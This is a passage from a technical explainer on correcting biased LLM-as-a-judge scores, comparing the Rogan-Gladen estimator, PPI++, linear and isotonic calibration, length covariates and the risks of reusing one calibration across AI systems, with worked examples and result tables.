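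Choosing the calibration answers well saves some labels. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, such as ten correct and ten incorrect answers, to get a rough idea of the two error rates. They then split the remaining labels so that

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]

For System A this comes to about one incorrect answer for every two correct ones. With 200 labels, the margin falls from 0.094 to 0.088. But an annotator usually has to label an answer to find out whether it is correct, so the method needs a source of answers already known, or at least likely, to be right or wrong.

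Lee and colleagues tested the intervals in a simulation with 1,000 judged answers, 200 calibration labels and the same two error rates. They tried 21 true accuracies from 0 to 1 and repeated each 10,000 times. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy tested. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it at all but a few accuracies.

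The simulated judge behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so a test on real verdicts is more informative. Chatbot Arena is a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Lee and colleagues treated these votes as the truth for six older models and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 trials, they randomly picked 10% of the votes for calibration and estimated win rates on the rest. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. However, the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

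The correction had mixed effects on the ranking of the six models. The next table gives the share of trials in which the estimated order exactly matched the order from the human votes.

| Judge | Votes used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

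If a judge's error rates are the same for every system and J is positive, a better system has a higher expected pass rate. The raw scores then rank the systems correctly, given enough answers, and a correction can only add noise. GPT-4.1 seems to have come close to meeting these conditions. Gemini 3 Flash never ranked the systems correctly, which suggests that its error rates varied between systems.

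### What has to stay the same

The Rogan-Gladen estimator assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, so the calibration answers can be easier or harder than those being evaluated. Lee and colleagues simulated a batch with an accuracy of 0.5 and calibration sets with accuracies from 0.25 to 0.75. The Rogan-Gladen estimator remained unbiased, but the estimators they compared it with did not.

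The assumption fails if something else, such as length, affects the judge. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of short incorrect answers but only 50% of long ones. A calibration set with equal numbers of short and long incorrect answers would give a specificity of 0.7. If a system writes only long answers and gets 60% of them right, its pass rate is 0.74. The formula corrects this only to 0.73, still far from the true 0.60.

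Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. This requires more human labels, and it works only for features that someone has thought to check. Lee and colleagues also treat the human labels as the truth, which is a strong assumption when people disagree about what makes a good answer.

### Relying less on a weak judge

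Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels instead. The judge's verdicts serve only to adjust for luck in which answers the humans happened to label. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that controls the size of the adjustment:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

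Suppose people label 200 of System B's answers, chosen at random, and find 63% correct. The judge marks 68% of those 200 correct but 66% of the rest, so the labelled answers were probably a little better than average. With λ = 0.64, the estimate of System B's accuracy is 0.63 − 0.64 × 0.02, or about 0.617.

With λ = 0 the method uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original PPI. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the batch, any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, because the two judged pass rates are equal on average. The choice of λ affects only the noise. When the judge has marked far more answers than people have labelled, the best value is

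λ = J·θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

This has the same form as the regularised inverse filter. The variance of the judge's verdicts, p(1 − p), has two parts. One is J²·S, where S = θ(1 − θ) is the variance of true correctness. The other, N, is the variance of the verdicts among answers that are equally correct. Substituting these gives

λ = J / (J² + N/S)

which is the formula for the best regularised filter, H/(H² + N/S), with J in place of H. As J approaches zero, 1/J grows without limit, but λ shrinks to zero.

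The table below shows the effect for a system with a true accuracy of 0.6, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, 200 random labels and unlimited judged answers. The margins are for 95% intervals and follow from variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026).

| J | 1/J | λ | Margin, labels alone | Margin, Rogan-Gladen | Margin, PPI++ |
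|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.79 | ±0.07 | ±0.05 | ±0.04 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.58 | ±0.07 | ±0.09 | ±0.05 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.19 | ±0.07 | ±0.34 | ±0.07 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | ±0.07 | ±0.69 | ±0.07 |

At a J of 0.1 the Rogan-Gladen interval is wider than the whole scale, while PPI++ has in effect stopped using the judge.

A regularised filter leaves a weak band too quiet, but PPI++ can give the judge's scores less weight without introducing bias, because it can rely on the human labels instead. The estimate can then be no more precise than those labels allow.

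According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), PPI++ never has a higher variance in large samples than an estimate that ignores the judge. But *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) says the improvements are often small or negligible in practice. One reason it gives is that PPI++ applies the same weight to every prediction, although a model may predict well on some kinds of item and badly on others.

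### How the two methods are related

Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimator is PPI++ with λ set to 1/J. The reason appears when someone reuses labels from a different batch. Suppose the labelled answers come from a system with an accuracy of 0.75, and the new system's accuracy is 0.50. With the judge from the earlier example, the pass rates are 0.75 and 0.60, so the estimate is

0.75 + λ × (0.60 − 0.75)

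Setting λ to 0.6, the best value for a random sample, gives 0.66, and setting it to 1 gives 0.60. Only λ = 1/J, about 1.67, gives the right answer of 0.50. The human labels now come from a different system from the one being scored, so the entire difference in accuracy between the two has to be estimated from the judge's verdicts, which requires the full inverse gain. Reusing labels across systems of different accuracy therefore means accepting the noise that comes with 1/J.

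This explains why Lee et al. and Chen et al. recommend different estimators. Chen et al. assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the batch. They prove that, in large samples, Rogan-Gladen then has a higher variance than the original PPI for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that PPI++ has the lowest variance possible. Two other methods have the same large-sample variance as PPI++. One is maximum likelihood, which fits θ, q1 and q0 together, and the other replaces each verdict with the estimated probability that the answer is correct, which for System B would be 0.82 after a pass and 0.18 after a fail.

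Their simulations used 2,000 answers, of which people had labelled 20, 100 or 200. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the original PPI intervals. When the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.2, and J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. They used a tenth of the votes for calibration, repeated the analysis 1,000 times, and computed 90% intervals. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them almost useless.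 PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time, as they should.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, averaging the human votes. A tenth of the data is 41 to 49 votes, and for that many votes the standard formula gives a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. So the best corrected intervals were no narrower than those a user could have got from the human votes alone, without any judge.

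### When human labels alone would do

Lee and colleagues asked when the Rogan-Gladen estimator beats a direct estimate from the same number of labels, assuming the judge can mark unlimited answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J has to exceed about 0.71 for the estimator to do better, meaning the judge is right more than 85% of the time. Even then, the estimator does better only at moderate accuracies. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only when the system's true accuracy is between about 0.17 and 0.83.

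None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Even better models may not meet it there, because each label is one person's vote and people disagree. On AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences between answers, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met the condition when it judged GPT-4's answers.

PPI++ has no such threshold, but Dorner and colleagues found a limit on how many labels it can save. With unlimited judged answers, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by

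1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the example with a J of 0.6, ρ² is 0.35, so 200 labels are worth about 308. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better from a random sample of labels and right-or-wrong verdicts.

They also prove that the multiplier is at most 2 if the judge's marks are right no more often than the evaluated system's answers. This is usually the case when a developer tests a new model that may be better than any available judge.

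The limit arises because a good system makes few mistakes for the judge to find. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and fails 90% of wrong ones. If the system's accuracy is 0.60, the multiplier is 2.7. If the accuracy is 0.95, the judge correctly fails 4.5% of all answers but wrongly fails another 9.5%, so only about a third of the answers it fails are wrong, and the multiplier drops to 1.3.

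Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by using one model's answers as the answer key for another's. The multiplier stayed below 2 except when the leading models of 2024 marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below 2 when GPT-4 judged conversations in the MT-Bench test. Replacing the right-or-wrong verdict with the judge's probability for each answer helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the multiplier slightly exceeded 2 for the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the system it marks.

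The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that can't solve an equation may still be able to substitute the proposed solution and see whether it works. The judge's verdicts can then be correct far more often than the system's answers, even when the system is very capable.

Reusing one calibration set for many systems can save more labels, since the limit assumes fresh labels for each system. Suppose a developer has 200 labels and wants to evaluate 20 systems, each with a true accuracy near 0.6, using a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. Splitting the labels evenly gives each system ten, for a margin of error of about ±0.30 from the labels alone, or ±0.24 with PPI++ at its best. If the developer instead uses all 200 labels to measure the judge's error rates once, and then applies the Rogan-Gladen estimator to every system, the margin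 is about ±0.09, provided that those error rates are the same for all 20.

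## Is one straight-line correction enough for graded scores?

A graded score, such as 7 out of 10, can be wrong by a different amount at each point on the scale, so two error rates aren't enough to describe the judge's errors. The simplest correction multiplies every score by one number and adds another. That is usually enough to fix a judge's average, but it can't fix a curved relationship between the judge's scores and the correct ones, or distinguish two answers that received the same score for different reasons. Those problems need more complex corrections, which take more labels to fit.

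### Two meanings of "linear"

Engineers call an inverse filter linear and statisticians call a straight-line correction linear, but they mean different things. A linear filter can apply a different gain at each frequency, so it can raise the bass by 20 decibels and leave everything else alone. A straight-line correction applies the same gain and offset to every score, more like a volume knob, which makes a thin recording louder without restoring its bass.

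Correcting a judge the way a filter corrects audio requires an equivalent of frequency. Frequency works well in audio because any sound can be split completely into frequencies, and a linear time-invariant chain treats each one separately. The recording also shows how much of each frequency it contains, so the filter can act on the right ones.

The usual candidates for correcting a judge's scores are covariates, which are measurable features of an answer such as its length or number of headings. A program can count these in any new answer, so the correction can depend on them. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied this idea to human votes by adding length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression that turns votes into model ratings. GPT-4o-mini then dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had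 by far the largest effect of the four features.

No list of covariates is complete, however. Headings and word counts leave out most of what a judge reads, including flattery, jokes and a confident tone, and researchers can't tell from the scores when to stop adding features. Covariates also overlap with one another and with quality. Li and colleagues give the example of working through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes an answer both longer and better. They accept that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation.

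Even a single covariate can be measured in several ways. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Answers of 20 and 40 tokens then differ by 0.33, and answers of 500 and 520 tokens by 0.02. The plain difference would be 20 tokens for both pairs.

### Fitting a straight line

The straight-line corrector is

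y = α + βj

where j is the judge's score and y is the estimate of the trusted one. α moves every score up or down, and β stretches or shrinks the gaps between them. Take the judge from earlier that gives 4 to an answer that deserves 2 and 6 to one that deserves 8. With α = −10 and β = 3, the line turns 4 back into 2 and 6 back into 8.

Real judges also make random errors, and these change the best value of β. Suppose the judge's score is a constant plus H times the true quality plus random error. If S is the variance of quality and N the variance of the error, a least-squares fit gives

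β = H / (H² + N/S)

The same formula gives the best regularised filter and the weight λ in PPI++. In the example, H is 1/3. If quality averages 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and the random error has a standard deviation of 1, then N/S is 1/9 and β is 1.5, half the factor of 3 that plain inversion would use.

The smaller β is right for estimating the quality of one answer. A score of 4 may come from a fairly good answer that the judge marked down by chance, so the best guess is 3.5 rather than 2. But the smaller β is wrong for comparing two systems whose answers have average qualities of 2 and 8. Random errors cancel in the averages, so the judge's average scores are 4 and 6. The fitted line turns these into 3.5 and 6.5, a gap of 3 points when the real gap is 6. Fitting a line to individual answers and then applying it to the averages of new systems may therefore understate the differences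 between them.

### What more labels can and cannot improve

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well a straight-line correction works. The test used 1,700 answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Morandi treated the average of the four ratings as the trusted label, then applied a formula to those labels to simulate a judge's scores. The formula made the judge too strict, added random error, gave a bonus to some wordy answers in the middle of the range, and made the scale slightly curved. Without the random error and the bonus, the judge's score rose by 1.14 points when quality improved from 3 to 4, and by 0.94 when it improved from 4 to 5.

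The two correctors were a straight line and a small neural network that could learn any smooth curve. Morandi fitted each first to 100 labelled answers and then to 1,500, and tested both on 200 others.

| Corrector | Labels | Average too low by | Mean absolute error per answer | Correlation with labels | Mismatch in spread and shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
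| Straight line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | −0.04 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | −0.04 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The last column shows the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a statistical distance that is 0 when the corrected scores have the same distribution as the labels.

Both correctors removed nearly all of the 0.71-point offset with 100 labels. Morandi points out that this is a weak test, because a corrector that gave every answer the average label would also pass it. The error per answer is a harder test, and more labels barely changed the line's result. In 50 repetitions with fresh random errors, its average error was 0.387 with 100 labels and 0.384 with 1,500.

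The line stops improving because it has only two parameters, and Morandi estimates that 30 to 50 labels are enough to fit them. The remaining error comes from the judge's randomness, which no function of the score can remove, and from the bend in the scale, which no straight line can correct. A line with a positive β also leaves the correlation and the order of the answers unchanged, so it can't fix cases where the judge ranks a worse answer above a better one.

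Morandi recommends the line for 50 to 100 labels and the network for about 1,000 or more. In the table, though, the network already has the smaller error per answer at 100 labels, and the line does better only on the average and the shape of the distribution. Most of the improvement still came from the line, which cut the error from 0.74 to 0.36, while the network with 1,500 labels cut it by only another 0.04.

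The size of that last gain is a poor guide to how much a network would help with real judges. Morandi built the bend into the judge because a line could not fit it, so the network was bound to improve on the line. A real judge's scale may bend more, less or not at all. The test also used GPT-4's ratings in place of people's, which are less consistent. The network's results come from a single run, and the line's error typically varied by 0.023 from one run to the next across the 50 repetitions.

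In a line that predicts the label from the judge's score, β is pushed above 1 when the judge compresses its scores toward the middle, and random error pulls it down. Morandi instead reads a β well below 1 as a sign of compression. Here β was 0.84, but the judge's scores were slightly more spread out than the labels (a standard deviation of about 1.1 against 1.04, estimated from β and the correlation).

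Morandi also suggests an alarm that goes off when, given the labels, there is more than a 5% chance that β is below 0.3, reasoning that a judge with so low a β no longer follows human opinion and correction is pointless. With enough labels, this alarm could miss a judge whose scores are compressed. If the scores have a third of the labels' spread and their correlation with the labels is only 0.2, β is 0.6. Checking the correlation as well would catch such a judge.

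### Curves that only go up

Monotone calibration allows the correction to be a curve, but it assumes a higher score from the judge never means lower expected quality. The standard method is isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the labels.

Suppose a judge gives four answers 3, 5, 6 and 8, and their trusted labels are 2, 6, 4 and 9. The label drops from 6 to 4 between the second answer and the third, so the method merges those two answers and gives both the average of their labels, 5. The curve then maps a score of 3 to 2, scores of 5 and 6 to 5, and a score of 8 to 9. The corrected scores average 5.25, the same as the labels, and the two averages match for any calibration set.

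*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used this method on answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. Five systems answered every prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model run a second time, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system told to give bad answers. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a cheap model, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so this test also compared one AI model with another.

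Excluding the deliberately bad system, calibration cut the typical error in a system's average score from 0.083 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are averages over many experiments with different numbers of answers and labels. Calibration hardly improved the ranking of the systems, raising the share of pairs in the right order from 90.9% to 91.8%. A rising curve can give two answers the same score but never reverses their order, so it changes the order of two systems only when their scores are spread differently along the scale.

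Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the Rogan-Gladen estimator on 9,999 human preferences, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Rogan-Gladen first has to turn each graded score into a yes or no. With J averaging 0.41, its 95% intervals had a margin of ±0.136, compared with ±0.015 for the calibrated scores. Some of that advantage doesn't come from using graded scores, because with labels from a random sample, PPI++ would also beat Rogan-Gladen by a factor of about 1/J, or 2.4, using the same yes-or-no verdicts.

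The advantage disappears when the mix of preferences in the calibration set differs from that in the data being scored, where people preferred the first answer in about 51% of pairs. When Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on a set where the figure was 30%, their estimate was 0.14 too low, and with 70% it was 0.14 too high. The Rogan-Gladen estimates stayed within 0.01 of the truth on average. A monotone curve has the same weakness as the fitted β, since both pull uncertain scores towards the average of the calibration set.

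### Refusing to correct

No labels support a fitted curve at scores above or below the range of the calibration set. A straight line still produces corrected scores there, and they look as trustworthy as those within the range. An isotonic curve goes flat, so every score above the highest labelled one gets the same value.

Landesberg and Narayan turn this into a rule. If more than 5% of a new system's scores fall outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at the edge, they don't report the system's average quality. They report only its rank and upper and lower limits on that average until someone has labelled answers in the missing range.

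The 5% threshold comes from the worst case. On a scale from 0 to 1, wrong values for 5% of the answers can shift the average by at most 0.05. The largest possible error is often smaller. Suppose 12% of a new system's answers score above the labelled range, and the curve gives them all 0.85. If higher scores mean better answers, their true average is between 0.85 and 1, so the system's average is too low by at most 0.12 × 0.15, or 0.018.

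Farina uses a large ε outside the sweep's frequency range for a similar reason. Most people who use AI judges have no such safeguard, and this one needs no extra labels.

However, the rule defines the labelled range by the highest and lowest labelled scores, so one unusual answer can extend the range across a region with no other labels. The rule also uses only the score, so it cannot detect when a new system's answers get ordinary scores for unusual reasons. Similarly, a map fitted to one version of a judge may fail on the next without the rule detecting it.

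### Equal scores for different reasons

Suppose a judge's score is the answer's quality plus one point for every 200 words.

| | Quality | Words | Judge's score | Best correction from the score alone | Correction using length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 200 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Answer B | 4 | 600 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Any function of the score, whether a line, a rising curve or a neural network, must give both answers the same number. If the calibration set contains equal numbers of each kind, the best choice is 5, which is wrong for both, and it would still be 5 with a million labels. A sound-level meter has the same limitation, because a bass note and a high note can give the same reading even though the loudspeaker weakened only one of them.

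Averaging doesn't remove the error either. If one system writes answers like A and another writes answers like B, the corrected scores show a tie between systems that are 2 points apart. A correction that uses the word count can subtract the bonus and separate them. But if the judge had given Answer B its extra points for bold text instead, using the word count would not help.

### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

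AlpacaEval, a test from 2023, shows how large the effect of length can be. A model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model to produce a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, but its win rate rose to 64.3% when researchers asked it to answer in as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, reported those figures and proposed a correction. They fitted a model of the judge's choices:

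probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term measures how good the evaluated model is compared with the baseline. The length term is a coefficient φ times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. Tanh levels off, so making a very long answer even longer barely changes this term. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

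To correct the win rate, they set the length term to zero and recompute. Suppose the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is zero, φ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, which makes the length term 0.76. The predicted chance of a win is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

The correction narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it also raised the rank correlation with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

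A model's developer could try to exploit the correction by truncating the answers the model was going to get wrong. The losses would then coincide with short answers, and the regression would attribute them to length. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a mild penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute a loss to the model first and to length only if the model doesn't fully explain it. This is another use of regularisation, here to protect against cheating as well as noise.

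Some sensitivity to length remained. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a 2024 paper, moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. Not all of this is error, because an answer can lose useful content when it gets shorter. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affects judges through the amount of information in an answer. Dubois and colleagues fitted their regression without human labels, so it could not separate a bias towards length from a justified preference for fuller answers.

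Landesberg and Narayan did use trusted labels when they added length to their calibration. They first fitted a smooth function of score and length, then ran isotonic regression on the result. This raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 91.8% to 94.4%. Five systems form ten pairs, so the gain is about one more correct pair in every four experiments. The error in the systems' average scores rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026.

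### Bridge and its 47 covariates

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, measured many covariates at once, and measured them against human opinion. Their method, Bridge, assumes that

judge's score = β × human score + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Each X is a covariate, and its γ measures how much more the judge rewards that feature than people do. The two scores are continuous and hidden, and a logistic model links them to the grades that people and judges actually give. The equation predicts the judge's score from the human score, the reverse of the straight-line corrector, so the correction subtracts the covariate terms from the judge's score and divides the result by β.

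For a choice between two answers with no ties, the judge's hidden score is the log-odds of its preference. If the judge is 80% sure that the second answer is better, the score is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Suppose β is 2, which means the judge is overconfident. Suppose also that γ for length is −0.5 and the second answer is one standard deviation longer. The human score is then (1.39 + 0.5)/2 = 0.94, which means a 72% chance that a person would prefer the second answer. Ignoring length would give 67%.

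Maia Polo and colleagues tried this with six judges on 5,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and on 2,780 human-graded answers from BigGen Bench, a test with detailed marking criteria. They started with 47 covariates, from word counts to an AI model's ratings of creativity. They then merged those that rose and fell together, which left 37 for Chatbot Arena and 31 for BigGen Bench.

Only a few covariates mattered for every judge. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges gave less credit than people did for length and for creative or engaging writing, and more credit for bold text. On BigGen Bench, all six gave less credit than people did for length and for a positive tone, and four gave more credit for blocks of code. Creativity and bold text made no clear difference on BigGen Bench, so a list that suits one set of tasks may not suit another.

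The result for length seems to contradict AlpacaEval, and it held for GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's own judge. Both findings can be true, because a judge may prefer long answers while people prefer them even more. Dubois and colleagues measured the judge's whole preference for length, while Bridge measures only how far it differs from people's. Removing the whole preference could overcorrect if the aim is to predict human preferences.

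Random error is another possible explanation. Suppose a judge has no bias about length but makes random mistakes, and people tend to prefer longer answers. Among answers the judge scores equally, people will on average prefer the longer ones. Bridge has no term for random error in the judge's hidden score, so it would record this as a bias against length. The correction would still improve predictions of human opinion, but γ would describe the judge poorly.

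Finding covariates also takes a lot of labels. With half of their data, Maia Polo and colleagues detected 60% of the effects that the full data had shown on BigGen Bench and 46% of those on Chatbot Arena. With a tenth of the data, which is still hundreds of labels, they detected 14% and 8%. They found no significant effects among technical questions on Chatbot Arena, but the smaller sample is a likely reason, because the estimated effect of length for several of the judges was about as large there as on other questions.

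Most of Bridge's improvement in predicting human judgments came without any covariates. With 20 to 320 labels, rescaling the judge's scores alone made them more accurate and better calibrated on both data sets. Covariates added a smaller gain on average across all kinds of answers. They matter more when the systems being compared differ in the feature a covariate measures, as the systems that wrote answers like A and B do, because rescaling doesn't remove the error from that feature, however many labels it uses.

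## Does a correction measured on one AI system hold for another?

An engineer can measure a loudspeaker once and use the same inverse filter on every song, because the loudspeaker changes every song in the same way. Developers would like to reuse a judge's error rates across AI systems, but this is safe only if the rates are the same for each system's answers. Lee and colleagues assume the rates are the same because developers usually keep the same judge and prompt. Their Chatbot Arena test doesn't check this assumption, since they measured the error rates separately for each system.

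### How a mismatch becomes an error

Suppose a developer measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity on System B and uses them to correct System A. Fiedler summarises the mismatch as

ΔJ = J on System A's answers − J on System B's answers

and shows that, with plenty of data, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of A's accuracy is wrong by

error = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J

Here θ is A's true accuracy, Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B, and J is the value for B. The part in square brackets is the gap between A's actual pass rate and the rate expected from B's error rates. Dividing by J restores the real differences that the judge's errors shrink, but it also magnifies this gap.

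A judge might have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on System B, so J is 0.6. System A gets 80% of its answers right, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge's specificity drops to 0.5. A's pass rate is then 0.82 instead of 0.78, and correcting it with B's rates gives an accuracy of 0.87 instead of 0.80. If J were 0.2, the same excess of 0.04 in the pass rate would produce an error of 0.20 in the corrected accuracy. Labelling more of B's answers would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

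ΔJ can also fail to show a mismatch. If sensitivity is 0.1 higher for A and specificity is 0.1 lower, ΔJ is zero, but A's pass rate is still 0.1 too high at any accuracy.

A shared correction divides the raw gap between two systems by J, so it can't reverse their order as long as J is positive. If the wrong system is ahead on raw scores, the correction increases its lead.

### Simulations

Fiedler simulated two systems whose true accuracies were 0.05 apart, with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were equal. In one series of runs, Fiedler kept ΔJ at 0.05 and varied J. The 95% intervals from the shared correction contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate values of J, and the problem worsened as J fell.

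The other series kept J at 0.3 for one system and raised ΔJ from zero. By the time ΔJ reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores. For example, with true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.75 and J values of 0.3 and 0.6, the pass rates are 0.56 and 0.65. The raw gap of 0.09 is already larger than the true gap of 0.05, and dividing it by 0.3 gives 0.30, six times the true gap. PPI++ stayed much closer to the truth in both series because it used labels from each system.

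### Four subjects from MMLU-Pro

To test on real answers, Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The trusted labels came from the answer key.

A third of the questions were used for calibration. The shared correction estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone, as if Qwen were an older system with labeled answers and Gemma a new one without any. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

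| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw scores | Shared correction | Separate Rogan-Gladen | Separate PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 | +0.137 |
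| Law, Mistral Large | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | −0.056 | +0.010 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.023 | +0.055 |

The shared correction was further from the true gap than the raw scores were in all eight rows, and in six of them its 95% interval did not contain the true gap. In biology with Mistral Large, the interval ran from −0.493 to −0.194, so a developer would have confidently concluded that the better model was much worse.

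In biology, the difference in J came mainly from sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, while its specificity was low for both (0.40 and 0.35). J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3, a ΔJ of −0.29. Favouritism towards related models can't explain this, because Gemma 4, which belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, also passed only 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 97.5% of Qwen's.

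These eight rows are a harsh test, though, because Fiedler chose two models of similar accuracy. A shared correction enlarges both the real difference and the mismatch, so it does better when the real difference is large. Suppose J is 0.5 and the mismatch shifts the raw gap by 0.05. The correction then beats the raw scores once the true gap exceeds 0.10 if the shift favours the weaker system, or 0.30 if it favours the stronger one.

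### What separate calibration costs

Measuring the error rates separately for each system produced Rogan-Gladen intervals that contained the true gap in all eight rows but were often too wide to be useful. In biology with Mistral Large, the interval ran from −0.635 to +0.528.

PPI++ did better, with intervals that contained the true value in seven rows. In mathematics with Mistral Large, the interval was −0.084 to +0.059. The exception was biology with Mistral Large, where its estimate put the right model ahead but gave the gap as 0.149 instead of 0.048. With J at 0.09, the PPI++ estimate for Gemma comes almost entirely from the labels. The labelled third of the questions probably happened to suit Gemma. The estimates for both judges used the same third, which would explain why both were too high by a similar amount.

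In biology, the shared correction needed labels for about 239 of Qwen's answers. Labelling the same questions for both models doubles that to 478. The PPI++ column in the table keeps the total the same by labelling half as many answers from each model. Doubling the PPI++ labels narrowed the margin in mathematics from about ±0.07 to ±0.04. Labelling later systems takes more work than this doubling, because each new system needs its own labels.

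Fiedler recommends reporting ΔJ with a confidence interval and treating an interval that excludes zero as a strong warning against sharing a correction. But an interval that includes zero doesn't mean a developer can safely share the correction to save labels. In four of the six rows where the shared correction missed the truth, the interval for ΔJ included zero. Checking sensitivity and specificity separately would have given a warning in two of those four, mathematics and engineering with Mistral Large.

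Landesberg and Narayan propose a more direct check for graded scores, which is to label about 50 to 200 of the new system's answers and test whether the corrected scores are right on average. In their five-system experiment, a calibration fitted to Llama 3.3 70B passed for the second run, the changed instructions and the larger Llama model. It failed for the deliberately bad system, whose corrected scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini's corrected scores for its own code were 0.065 too high.

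The check catches large failures, but the gaps between competing systems are often small. Using 200 right-or-wrong labels typically leaves a margin of error of about ±0.06, which is wider than the true gap in any of Fiedler's four subjects. A developer who has labelled 200 of the new system's answers can also use those labels directly in PPI++.

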